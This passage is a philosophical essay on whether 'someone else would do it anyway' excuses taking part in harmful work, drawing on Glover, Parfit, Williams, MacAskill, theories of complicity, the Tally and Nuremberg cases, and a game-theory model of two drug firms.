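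Glover discussed a scientist in this position in 1975, along with British arms sales to South Africa. He pointed out that the argument would also excuse working as a hired killer, supervising the gas chambers at Belsen or being the chief torturer for the South African police, since someone will always be willing to do these jobs. Most of us don't take the excuse seriously in those cases. But Glover thought the argument was very hard to answer for anyone who believes, as he did, that moral decisions should depend mainly on their consequences. He eventually accepted it, within limits.

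### Glover's limits

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, answered that the result depends on how we describe what everyone is doing. The chemist proposes to accept a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everybody in that position accepted, the same research would go ahead with different staff. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be at the mercy of those that hadn't.

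Glover's argument about side effects is more successful. The chemist's refusal could have other effects even if her replacement is certain to do the same laboratory work. She might find more useful research to do. If she refuses on principle, she may slightly damage the standing of weapons research among her colleagues, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the shortage of science jobs. She can also campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

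Taking the job might also change her. Glover imagined a scientist who accepts partly to slow the research down, by working as little as he can without getting fired. He would be acting on the lesser-harm version of the argument, but he would have to deceive his employer every day. Glover doubted that people can easily confine such a habit to one part of their lives. The scientist might also come to loathe himself, however sound he thought his reasons were, and Glover believed that people need some self-respect to act morally.

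Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people start selling a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. A small party that does badly in one election may lose voters at the next because they think it can't win. Refusals could work the same way if each one made the next a little easier.

One refusal may seem too small to affect a spiral noticeably. Glover answered this with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done his share of the harm. This reasoning applies when the harm grows with the number of people who take part, but it doesn't answer the chemist's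 argument that the research itself would be the same without her.

Glover also considered fairness. Someone who doesn't vote because their party is sure to win leaves the work to other people, which Lyons compared to letting others push a car uphill. Glover replied that the others have to push harder if one person stops pushing, but nobody has to vote harder because someone else stayed at home. One objection, in the notes from Pomona College, is that shirking might be unfair even if it burdens nobody. But the chemist doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly unless scientists have agreed to boycott the work and she breaks the agreement.

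None of these limits covers every case. Glover described an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work, whose refusal would influence nobody. He thought we should accept the argument when side effects don't give us a good enough reason to refuse. He added that it might sometimes be better not to say so in print, since most people are too inclined to favour their own interests.

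Relying on side effects is a problem because a hired killer can also be obscure and poor, so his refusal may have little effect on others. Even if it might improve the moral attitudes of other hired killers, the main objection to his work is surely what he does to the person he shoots.

### Two assassins

On the counterfactual account of harm, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the agent had acted differently. The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended this account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and it often gives the right answer. In one of his examples, you can save either one man's life or another man's arm. If you don't save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. You should save the arm, because the first man will live whatever you do.

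Suppose two assassins are waiting on separate rooftops, each ready to fire if the other doesn't. The first shoots a politician dead. If he hadn't, the second would have killed her a moment later. The first assassin deprived her of only that moment of life, so on the counterfactual account he hardly harmed her. The second didn't harm her either, since he never fired. The account therefore implies that nobody did her any serious harm, even though she was murdered.

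Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, because the first shot preempts the second. In a related example from Parfit, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Again, neither shooter makes a difference, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that they do nothing wrong.

The first assassin can give the same defense as the chemist. If we still think he acted wrongly, we need to explain why, and there are several possible explanations.

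#### He caused her death

The simplest answer is that the first assassin's bullet killed the politician. This requires a theory on which someone can cause a death that would have happened anyway. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) discusses one from the philosopher David Lewis, on which one event causes another if it affects whether, when or how the other happens. Without the first shot, the politician would have died slightly later from a different bullet, so on this theory the first assassin caused her death.

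On this theory, too many things count as causes. A breeze that moved the bullet slightly also affected how the politician died. We can exclude the breeze by ignoring very small differences, but then we have to explain why the extra moment of life isn't one of them.

It is also unclear how much causing a death matters by itself. In another of Parfit's examples, someone tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save another person, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the bystander should do it. The bystander causes the death, but the poisoned man is no worse off. If causing a death were a serious harm in itself, the bystander would have to justify that harm, but Parfit saw no serious harm to justify.

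*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) offers a newer causal theory. It holds that you have a reason not to do something if a harm might or might not happen and your act would bring it closer to happening, even if your act doesn't settle the matter. One drive in a petrol car can therefore be among the many causes of climate change. The theory is harder to apply to the chemist, because we have to decide what might happen. If we treat the other candidates' willingness as fixed, the research will go ahead regardless and she has no such reason to refuse. She has one only if we count it as a real possibility that they would all refuse too, which she knows will not happen.

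#### He did his share of the harm

We could instead divide the death between the two people who fired at once, making each responsible for half. Parfit rejected this method because following it can lead rescuers to save fewer people. Suppose four people standing on a platform can lift 100 trapped miners to safety, and four people are already on their way. A fifth could join them or save ten other people by himself. If he joins, his share of the rescue is 20 lives, so by this method joining is better than saving the ten. But the miners would have survived without him, so joining would save no one else and the ten would die.

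#### He was one of a group that harmed her

Parfit's own solution was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The two people who fired at once together harmed their victim, because he would have lived if neither had fired.

He needed a rule for who belongs to the group, since the victim would also have lived if the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. He chose the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which leaves out Astaire.

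Parfit's appeal to group harm works less well for replaceability, because his two shooters both fired, while a replacement usually hasn't done anything yet. The second assassin had at least taken a rifle up to a roof, but the chemist's replacement may not even know the job exists. A group that harmed the weapon's victims would have to include everyone who would have accepted the job, and most of those people have done nothing except be willing.

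Parfit's rule can also assign blame to the wrong party. Suppose a country sells bombs only because a rival would otherwise sell them, and would stop if the rival gave up the trade. The rival alone could then have spared the victims, so it is the smallest group. Under the rule, the rival harmed the victims even though it sold nothing, and the country that sold the bombs did not harm them. The same reasoning clears the bystander in the poison example, where it seems right because the bystander is saving a life, but it is much less convincing for a country earning money from the bombs.

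The rule doesn't protect a seller that would carry on without any rivals, so it matters whether someone would still do the work if nobody else would. Joseph Rotblat clearly would not have, since he left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. Boris Johnson warned that suspending arms sales would damage the economy, which suggests that Britain had a reason to sell arms whatever other countries did.

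Petersson doubts that the group explains why the shooters acted wrongly. We count the two shooters as members of the group, but not Fred Astaire, because of how their acts relate to the death. That causal link could then be what makes each act wrong, whether or not there is a group. But then we again have to say which causes matter.

Parfit gave up the solution. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He now said that neither shooter's act was wrong when judged by its actual effects, although the two together acted wrongly. Whether to blame them depends on what they intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder and is as guilty as if he had succeeded alone. If they had agreed to fire, each had made the other more likely to do so.

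In the remaining case, they had no agreement, but each had reason to be certain that the other would fire. Parfit found nothing wrong with the effects of either act, and thought that any blame would depend on their motives. The chemist who is certain she would be replaced is in much the same position. On this view, we might blame her if she is keen to see the weapon used, but have little to say against her if she needs the money for her family.

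All these repairs have serious problems, but I am more confident that the assassin acted wrongly than I am in any theory of harm. If he did act wrongly, the moral premise is false as a general rule, because he left nobody appreciably worse off. It may still be true in more ordinary cases.

### Could the victims object?

MacAskill defends the argument in one such case, where Sophie takes a job at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her pay. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so he assumes that it harms everyone slightly, whoever emits it. If Sophie's replacement would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks that every one of the people worst affected by climate change would want her to take it, because they might gain from her donations and would lose nothing.

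He compares Sophie to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives after a protest against the government. The soldiers offer to free 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one, but will shoot all 20 if he refuses. Whichever captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, so he makes nobody worse off and saves 19 people. Williams was attacking utilitarianism, but he wrote that "the utilitarian is probably right in this case". He objected that utilitarians reach the answer too easily, without seeing what the killing means for Jim's integrity.

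Jim's case is a good argument against the view that we must never do a harm that someone else would otherwise do. But it doesn't show that such a harm needs no justification. Suppose the soldiers are going to shoot all 20 captives whatever Jim does, and they offer him $1,000 to shoot one of them. The captive he shoots is again no worse off, and Jim is richer. Most people would still think he should refuse the money. The moral premise can't explain the difference, since nobody is worse off in either version, but the 19 lives Jim saves in the original version can.

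Most people who use the replaceability argument are more like an engineer who keeps his pay than like Sophie, who gives hers away. Climate victims might ask Sophie to take the job because of what she gives, but they would have no reason to ask the engineer. He wouldn't make them worse off either, so they couldn't object on that ground, but he would still need some other justification if his work was seriously wrong.

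MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as killing for hire or guarding a concentration camp, even if someone else would certainly take the job. This is partly because he thinks there are strong moral reasons against these careers that don't depend on consequences.

He also concedes that a replacement will often harm different people. His example is a trader whose speculation makes wheat prices more volatile, which hurts poor people. Another trader would have made different trades and hurt other people. In some of the earlier cases, the replacement may harm the same person. A smoker who can't buy cigarettes at CVS may buy them at a petrol station, and a state that loses one supplier of execution drugs may kill the same prisoner with another drug. But bombs from a different supplier may arrive on a different day and hit a different street.

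When the victims differ, the counterfactual account no longer favours the seller, because somebody dies who would otherwise have lived. A defender could reply that nobody knows in advance whom the bombs will kill. If every resident of a city faces the same risk from British bombs as from French ones, the sale doesn't make anyone's prospects worse. But this reply works only if each resident's own risk is the same either way, not just the city's overall risk. More accurate bombs, for example, might make people near a military base less safe and everyone else safer.

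MacAskill answers that it can be acceptable to harm different people if the harm is an unintended side effect and enough good comes of it. If the trader does less harm than her replacement would, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he compares her to someone who bombs a munitions factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. In that case she needs to do far more good than harm, since it would not be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

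A trader who keeps her earnings can't meet this standard by pointing out that someone else would have done equal harm. The standard doesn't obviously help the chemist either, even if she gives her pay away. She may hope nobody ever uses the weapon, but she can't easily describe its ability to kill people as a side effect of her work.

### When the replacement is only likely

In real life, we are rarely certain that someone else will do the harm if we refuse, so we need a way to weigh a small chance of preventing a great harm.

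Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a shop that orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher orders another crate after every 25th sale, so most purchases make no difference to how many he orders. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

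Parfit applied the same reasoning to voting. He cited an estimate that one voter in a large, closely fought state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. But the result would affect 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to one American, minus the burden of voting. He considered it a mistake to ignore a chance just because it is tiny.

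We can apply this to the chemist if we stop assuming that someone would certainly replace her. Suppose that if she takes the job, the weapon will kill 1,000 people, and she will donate the extra pay, which is certain to save ten lives. If she refuses, there is a small chance that the employer will find nobody and the project will fail, but also a chance that it will find someone more zealous.

| If she refuses | Probability | Effect on deaths | Expected effect |
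|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the job | 2% | 1,000 fewer | 20 fewer |
| An equal takes it | 90% | None | 0 |
| Someone more zealous takes it | 8% | 100 more | 8 more |
| Total | 100% | | 12 fewer |

Refusing has a 98% chance of saving nobody, but it saves 12 lives on average, which is more than the 10 she could save by taking the job and donating the money. If she meant to keep the money, the case for refusing would be much stronger.

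A participant who counts the small chance that nobody will step in also has to count the small chance that someone more zealous will. If that second chance were 15% instead of 8%, refusing would save only five lives on average, and taking the job would do more good.

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson sets out an objection to the expected-harm reply. Food reaches customers through long supply chains with plenty of waste and spare stock. If one person buys one chicken fewer, the shop may throw one more away, with no effect on the farm. On this view, a single purchase can't be expected to affect how many animals suffer, so giving up the meal deprives the customer of a small pleasure and achieves nothing.

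Kagan allows for some of this, noting that a farm may change its output only after many shops have changed their orders, and perhaps by 1,000 birds at a time. That makes each purchase less likely to matter but increases the harm when it does. Budolfson's objection succeeds only if waste and spare stock reduce the probability by a larger factor than the harm grows. This seems unlikely for a customer who knows nothing about the supply chain. Shops that keep throwing chickens away have a reason to order fewer, and she can't tell how close they are to doing so.

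The objection is stronger when people know how much slack there is. If the chemist knows that 50 equally good people have applied for her job, she knows that one of them can take her place, much as spare stock can absorb one unsold chicken, whatever the average effect of a refusal across the industry. The objection is weaker for a firm that supplies a large part of a market, because its withdrawal may be too big for spare stock or capacity to absorb.

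Budolfson thinks some purchases are wrong even if they make no difference, because of how essential the harm is to what the person is doing.

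## Is refusing to take part more than keeping one's hands clean?

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Williams also invented a character called George, whose situation is closer to ordinary working life than Jim's. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons.

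The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses the job, it will go to a man his own age who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man wants George to take the job partly because of that zeal. So R is 1 and k is above 1, and the facts fit the lesser-harm version of the argument. Williams thought that utilitarians would have to tell George to take the job, and that they would be wrong.

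### What George's integrity protects

For Williams, a person acts with integrity when he acts on the convictions he takes most seriously. Williams called these convictions commitments, to distinguish them from tastes, and gave the abolition of chemical and biological warfare as an example. A utilitarian can count George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, which is outweighed if acting against it would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams objected that this total depends partly on what other people plan to do. On the utilitarian view, George would have to build these weapons himself because a keener chemist wants to build them.

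The utilitarian answer relies on what Williams called negative responsibility, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra weapons his rival develops. Williams thought this overlooks the rival's own decision to use the opportunity that George's refusal creates.

Unlike Glover, Williams didn't rely on side effects. He doubted that George's example would influence anyone, since George held no public position and other chemists had probably made up their minds. He also thought a consistent utilitarian should give almost no weight to George's guilt about taking the job, because the guilt is a mistake if taking the job is right.

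However, integrity can explain only why George may refuse the job, not why anyone else should. MacAskill points out that many graduates have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance, and some have not yet formed any deep commitments. A chemist who had never thought about weapons research would not compromise his integrity by taking George's job, and the keen rival would be true to himself by accepting it.

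To explain that, we need an objection to the work itself. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi counts developing ever more lethal germ weapons among the jobs that are wrong for anybody to do. He suggests that such jobs involve killing or badly injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. But George's rival would do the same things, so a defender of the argument will ask what George would add. Theories of complicity try to explain why it would be wrong for George to take part without claiming that he would add anything.

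### Taking part without making a difference

Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, uses a bank robbery to ask who belongs to the "they" who robbed the bank. In his example, two men plan the robbery. One recruits a driver, who knows he is helping with a robbery but not that the target is a bank. The other buys a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked his police record but didn't. The robbers kill a guard during the robbery.

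Kutz's answer depends on what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. The driver has this intention, but the careless dealer intended only to sell a gun, so whatever he did wrong, he did not join the robbery. Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes.

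Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains the principle with Kutz's example of the Allied airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew affected how many people died. Levine thinks something would still be wrong with an airman who said he therefore didn't care what had happened. The airman has a connection to those deaths that a person at home in Iowa lacks, and that connection calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps work for peace with Germany.

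Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider how bad the main wrong is, whether the contributor acted freely, and what the contributor knew or should have known. They judge how much the contribution mattered by how essential it was, how close it was to the main wrong, and whether the contributor helped to plan that wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the complicity worse.

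Suppose a company sells rotor bearings to an army that uses its helicopters to attack villages. The managers have read reports of the attacks. A rival could deliver identical bearings the same week.

Under Kutz's principle, whether the managers are accountable for the attacks depends on how the company is involved. If it sells the bearings from a catalogue to any buyer, its managers know about the attacks but may not intend to play any part in them. They are more culpable than the gun dealer, who didn't know about the robbery, but they are not clearly participants. If the company has a contract to keep the helicopters ready for the campaign and sends engineers to the base, it is doing its part in the army's operation. The managers are then accountable for the attacks, even if the rival would have supplied the bearings instead.

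Lepora and Goodin's factors give a more gradual result. The ratings here are illustrative.

| Factor | Rival could supply the bearings | No rival could |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the attacks | Very high | Very high |
| Freedom to refuse | High | High |
| Knowledge of the attacks | High | High |
| How essential the bearings are | Low | High |
| Closeness to the attacks | Moderate | Moderate |
| Part in planning | None | None |
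| Shared purpose | None | None |

Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the wrong by the contributor's responsibility and by the size of the contribution, then add something for any shared purpose. Say the attacks score 100 for badness and the managers 0.9 for responsibility. If nobody else could supply the bearings, the contribution might score 0.6, for a total of 54. If a rival is ready to supply them, the contribution might score only 0.2, for a total of 18. In this example, the rival's existence removes two-thirds of the blame, but the company is still complicit.

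That seems closer to how most people would judge the company than either full blame or none. But it requires the contribution to score above zero even when the rival is certain to deliver. Lepora and Goodin require only that a contribution might have been essential in some plausible course of events. Katz, who applies their account to shoppers buying from companies that do wrong, argues that a purchase contributes causally even when so many others buy that it makes no difference. Similarly, the bearings in the helicopters kept them flying, though others would have done the same job. As in the case of the first assassin's bullet, the difficulty is saying which causes matter.

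Kutz avoids that difficulty, but his principle can excuse people too easily. Under it, a manager could avoid counting as a participant in the army's project by taking care to think only about invoices. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* addresses this by proposing that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they serve. An engineer whose job is to keep the helicopters flying could then be complicit even if he privately hopes they miss their targets.

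### Judge Tally's telegram

Criminal courts have long had to decide whether someone can be guilty of helping with a crime that would have happened anyway. On 4 February 1894, Robert Ross fled Scottsboro, Alabama, by carriage. He had had an affair with a woman of the Skelton family, and four armed Skelton men rode after him. A relative of Ross telegraphed a warning to Stevenson, the town he was heading for. John Tally, a local judge and the Skeltons' brother-in-law, then telegraphed the operator there, asking that Ross not be allowed to get away. The operator saw the carriage arrive but didn't go out to deliver the warning. The Skeltons shot Ross dead near the station.

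The state impeached Tally, and in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge*, the Supreme Court of Alabama found that he had aided the murder and removed him from office. The court held that a person is an accomplice if his help made the killing easier, or took from the victim "a single chance of life", even if the victim would probably have been killed anyway. One judge dissented, partly because he wasn't sure that the warning would have reached Ross in time without Tally's telegram.

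Wanting the crime to happen was not enough, though. Tally had also kept watch at the Scottsboro telegraph office, but the Skeltons didn't know this, so his watching couldn't have encouraged them. The judges cited an earlier case in which a man came upon a mob attacking a prisoner and shouted that they should kill the prisoner. The man escaped conviction because nothing showed that the mob had heard him. So in Alabama an accomplice had to contribute something to the crime, but it could be something the criminals didn't need.

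Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, defends the first half of that rule, arguing that nobody can be implicated in a wrong without contributing causally to it. An accomplice differs from the principal, the person who commits the crime, because the accomplice's contribution works through the principal's choices.

Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that people can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without their help. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools can be an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a person who tries to help and fails can also be an accomplice. Kutz's main example is the US government lawyers whose memoranda after the September 2001 attacks cleared the way for the torture of prisoners. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened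 even if they had refused to sign, but that they were still complicit.

Refusing might have made more difference in this example than he suggests. Lawyers at the State Department and in the military objected, but the office that issued the memoranda could bind the whole executive branch, so its view prevailed. The memoranda also gave interrogators a possible defence against prosecution. If some interrogators would have held back without that protection, a refusal to write the memoranda would have made a difference.

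None of this makes the bearings company a criminal. According to Kutz, most American courts require an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, while British courts at the time he wrote could convict someone who knew that they were helping. Many harmful industries are legal anyway. Legislators have practical reasons to ignore replaceability, since otherwise every member of a large gang could argue that the others would have committed the crime without them. An English statute of 1861, quoted in Kaiserman (2021), *Against Accomplice Liability*, makes anyone who aids a serious crime liable to the same punishment as the person who commits it. That is harsher than Lepora and Goodin's sliding scale, and few people would want to treat every small contributor so severely outside a courtroom. Still, the cases show that judges have found a workable idea of helping that doesn't require the help to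 be necessary.

### Officials who stayed

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews and others across eastern Europe. Several of them said that refusing would have been useless because their successors would have carried out the order. The judges replied that nobody could know what a successor would have done. He might have been reluctant too, and a series of refusals might have made the order unworkable. In any case, the tribunal was trying the defendants for what they had done themselves.

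Franz Schlegelberger had a better case on the facts. He ran the German Ministry of Justice in 1941 and 1942, and told the tribunal that he had stayed because he feared a worse man would replace him. The judges accepted that there was much truth in this. Under his successor, Otto Thierack, the police took over much of the courts' work and murdered thousands of people. The judges still convicted Schlegelberger and sentenced him to life in prison in 1947. They found that he had kept the police out by having his ministry do their dirty work, including the persecution of Poles and Jews through the courts.

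Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the Foreign Office, said he had stayed to work for peace and to help the resistance to Hitler. The judges believed much of this. They convicted him anyway, partly because his office had raised no objection when the SS asked about deporting Jews from France to Auschwitz. They reasoned that a man can't consent to murder because he hopes it will help him get rid of the chief murderer.

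Schlegelberger's trial is the most useful of the three because the judges didn't dispute that his successor was worse. They looked at what he had done to keep his post, which included giving the regime much of what it wanted from his successor. An official who stays to prevent greater harm therefore has to show that he prevented it, not just that his replacement was worse.

### The people who pay for a refusal

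Suppose George refuses the job, which leaves his children worse off, and his rival finishes a nerve agent two years earlier than George would have. An army uses it in a war during those two years and kills 500 people. All of them would have lived if George had taken the job and worked slowly. He can tell their families that he had nothing to do with it, but they might answer that they blame him for staying out of it, because he could have saved the victims and chose to have a clear conscience instead.

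This clean-hands objection has most force when the victims themselves would want the person to take part. Williams admitted that the captives in front of Jim have no interest in his integrity. Gardner finds a similar puzzle in the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man might let a lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner sympathizes with those who think that everyone should care about preventing wrongs, no matter who commits them. On that view, it is self-indulgent to care more about staying innocent than about how many wrongs there are.

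MacAskill supports the point with two historical examples. Oskar Schindler's munitions factories let him save his Jewish workers, and MacAskill thinks Schindler would have been right to run them even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer. Friedrich Engels opposed capitalism but worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill sees more integrity in this than in refusing to work there, because it shows how much Engels was willing to put up with for communism. He challenges anyone who objects to harmful careers to explain either what Schindler and Engels did wrong or why the objection doesn't apply to them.

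Engels's case is easier to explain than George's. Engels opposed an economic system, and a person in Victorian England could hardly earn a living outside it. His firm would have spun cotton without him, and he didn't object to cotton. George objects to the chemical weapons that he would be hired to make.

Schindler's case is harder, because he supplied an army that he came to despise. But he went to occupied Kraków to make money, and began rescuing people only after he saw what was happening there. His example is good evidence that someone already working in a harmful industry should sometimes stay, but weaker evidence that a decent person should join one. He also did much more than cause less harm than another factory owner would have. He bribed officials, protected particular people, and could count how many of them were still alive.

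Williams replied that people who call George squeamish are treating his reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, which would weigh very little against other people's lives. To George, the reluctance expresses the thought that making these weapons is wrong, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the thought is false.

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*, Williams distinguished two people who might refuse for what look like the same reasons. One is thinking about the weapons and the people they would kill, while the other is self-indulgent because he is thinking about himself as the sort of person who refuses. We could often tell them apart by what they do next. If George cares about the victims, he has reason to campaign against the laboratory and warn people about his rival, whereas the self-indulgent man can be satisfied with having refused.

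This reply defends George's motives, but it doesn't help the 500 people and may even count against him. MacAskill describes a campaigner who loathes oil companies because they damage the climate, and argues that her loathing is a mistake if she could do more for the climate by joining one. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George. But if George only wants fewer chemical weapons to exist, then by the same reasoning he should take the job and work slowly. His integrity supports refusal only if part of his commitment is that he won't make such weapons himself. Many people have commitments like that. For example, a doctor who refuses to carry out executions doesn't usually change her mind when she hears that a clumsier colleague will do it.

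Gardner gives a practical argument for refusing. Even if everybody's wrongs matter equally, people are usually better placed to prevent their own. George can be certain that he won't develop a nerve agent if he stays out of the laboratory. He can be much less certain how zealous his rival would be, or how slowly he himself could work before someone noticed. The story that produced the 500 deaths fixed both of these facts in advance.

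### Forgetting that it was evil

The German-born philosopher Hannah Arendt distrusted the lesser-harm version because of its effect on officials like Schlegelberger. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she observed that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. She argued that the Nazi government had used lesser-evil reasoning to get officials and the public used to its crimes. It introduced its measures against the Jews one at a time, and at each stage some people went along on the grounds that refusing would make things worse, until the measures could get no worse.

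Her argument is about a sequence of choices, so it can hold even if each choice avoided a greater harm. An official who accepts a harm of 10 to avoid one of 12 has reduced the harm by 2. Suppose his acceptance makes it easier for the government to demand 20 the following year, and he agrees again to avoid 22. He can say he reduced the harm both times, even though it has doubled, because he compares himself each time with his replacement and never with where he started. The argument is weaker where nobody is trying to escalate, as in a petrol company, which doesn't need its engineers to get used to anything worse than producing petrol.

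Arendt also denied that being replaceable makes a person less guilty. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, had suggested that almost anyone could have taken his place. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she answered that there is an abyss between what he actually did and what others might have done.

Insiders can also change without any government planning it. Cholbi compares choosing a career with choosing whom to marry, because both partly determine who we become. MacAskill accepts that colleagues may corrupt an idealist, and suggests that she protect herself by publicly announcing that she will give away her income or by signing a legal deed that commits her to it. She could also try the job for a year or two to find out how great the risk is.

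These remedies suit a donor much better than they suit George. Anyone can check whether a banker has made her donations, but George can't announce that he has joined a weapons laboratory to hold it back. A trial period is also flawed, because the job will have changed the person who judges the results. After two years, George might find the work less troubling, and he couldn't easily tell whether he had learned something about it or just got used to it.

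The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* makes the related criticism that most people who do harm think of themselves as good. The drug trafficker Pablo Escobar built houses, schools and health centres in Colombia, and probably saw himself as a national hero. The post also notes that a banker who gives to charity can feel wholly responsible for the good she does, while she shares responsibility for the harm with everyone else in her industry. Similarly, people who believe their replacement would do more harm often know their own good intentions well but know very little about their replacement's.

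### When someone else is certain to do it

There is no such uncertainty in the case of the chemist with an equally able replacement, where R and k are both 1. She won't become corrupted, and nobody will follow her example. If complicity matters, she has a reason to refuse even here, because she would be helping to make a weapon that kills people. The no-difference version doesn't answer this reason, because it shows at most that the victims would be no better off if she refused, and the reason doesn't depend on their being better off.

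Cholbi unintentionally shows that replaceability works differently for good deeds than for harmful ones. In his example, a biochemist called Gina turns down a job lobbying for a drug that would save premature babies, because she would rather do research. He thinks she may do so, partly because several of her classmates could lobby equally well. That seems right, just as I needn't jump into a pond to save a child if someone else is about to pull the child out. But it doesn't follow that I may push a child in if someone else is about to do it.

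The reason against taking part can still be outweighed. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity always counts against an act, but that the act can still be right overall. Kutz's principle is compatible with this, since it concerns what people must answer for afterwards. Schindler had to answer for the goods he supplied to the German army, but he could justify supplying them because his factory protected its Jewish workers.

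How good the answer must be depends on the work. In a comment on the Uehiro post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that replaceability should count only in jobs that cause harm indirectly, and not in jobs that violate people's rights, such as killing for hire. The post's author doubts that the distinction is so clear, and imagines ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Lepora and Goodin's factors handle such cases better than a single distinction does. An accountant at an oil company contributes little and is far from the harm, so an ordinary salary and a family to support may be reason enough to take the job. A torturer inflicts the harm himself, so his complicity is almost absolutely prohibited, though Jim's case suggests that even killing is sometimes permissible.

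George's job is much closer to the torturer's than to the accountant's, because his research is meant to produce weapons that kill people. His salary isn't a good enough reason to take it. Slowing the research might be, if he had strong evidence that his rival was dangerously keen and that George could hold the work back for years without anyone noticing, but his only evidence is the opinion of one older colleague who wants him to take the job.

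## What follows if every participant reasons this way?

So far we have taken it as given that someone else is willing to do the chemist's job. But that person may be willing for the same reason she is. If each of them would refuse the job unless they expected the other to take it, their prediction that someone else will do it is true only because they both believe it.

### Two reluctant firms

Suppose two drug companies could each sell a new and very addictive painkiller. Either could supply every customer alone, so the harm to the public is the same whether one sells it or both do. Each company's managers dislike this harm enough to give up $6 million to prevent it. A company that sells the drug alone makes $5 million. If both sell it, competition cuts each company's profit to $2 million.

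The table shows how one company fares, in millions of dollars, counting the harm as a loss of 6 whoever causes it.

| | Rival stays out | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | 0 | −6 |
| Company sells | −1 | −4 |

If the rival stays out, selling isn't worth it, because the company would earn 5 and cause a harm that it counts as 6. If the rival sells, the harm happens anyway, so the company does better to sell and earn 2. Both staying out and both selling are therefore stable outcomes, because neither company would gain by changing course alone. Both would much prefer the outcome where neither sells.

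The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If p is the probability that the rival sells, staying out costs 6p on average and selling costs 1 + 3p. The two are equal when p is one-third, so a company will sell if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. It might think so even if it doesn't believe the rival is greedy, because it suspects that the rival expects it to sell.

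Once both are selling, each can truthfully say that the other would have sold the drug anyway. All the factual premises of the no-difference version are true of each company, and yet the two of them have produced a harm that neither wanted. (Parfit's principle of group harm fits this case better than it fits the chemist's, because both companies have acted.)

Restraint is less stable if one company cares a little less about the harm. If the rival counts the harm as only 4, it comes out 1 ahead by selling when the reluctant company stays out. When the reluctant company sells, the rival loses 2 by selling and 4 by staying out. The rival therefore sells in either case. The reluctant company can predict this, so it sells too. The reluctant company ends up at −4 and the rival at −2, though both would have been at zero if neither had sold.

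The trap depends on the replacement share, R, being close to 1. If a second seller increased the harm from 6 to 9, the reluctant company would end up at −7 by following its rival into the market and at −6 by staying out, so it would stay out even if it were certain that the rival would sell. In most markets, competitors replace only part of what a seller withdraws, so fear of a rival is a weaker reason to enter than it would be for an invention that only one firm needs to release.

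### Eight people and eight mice

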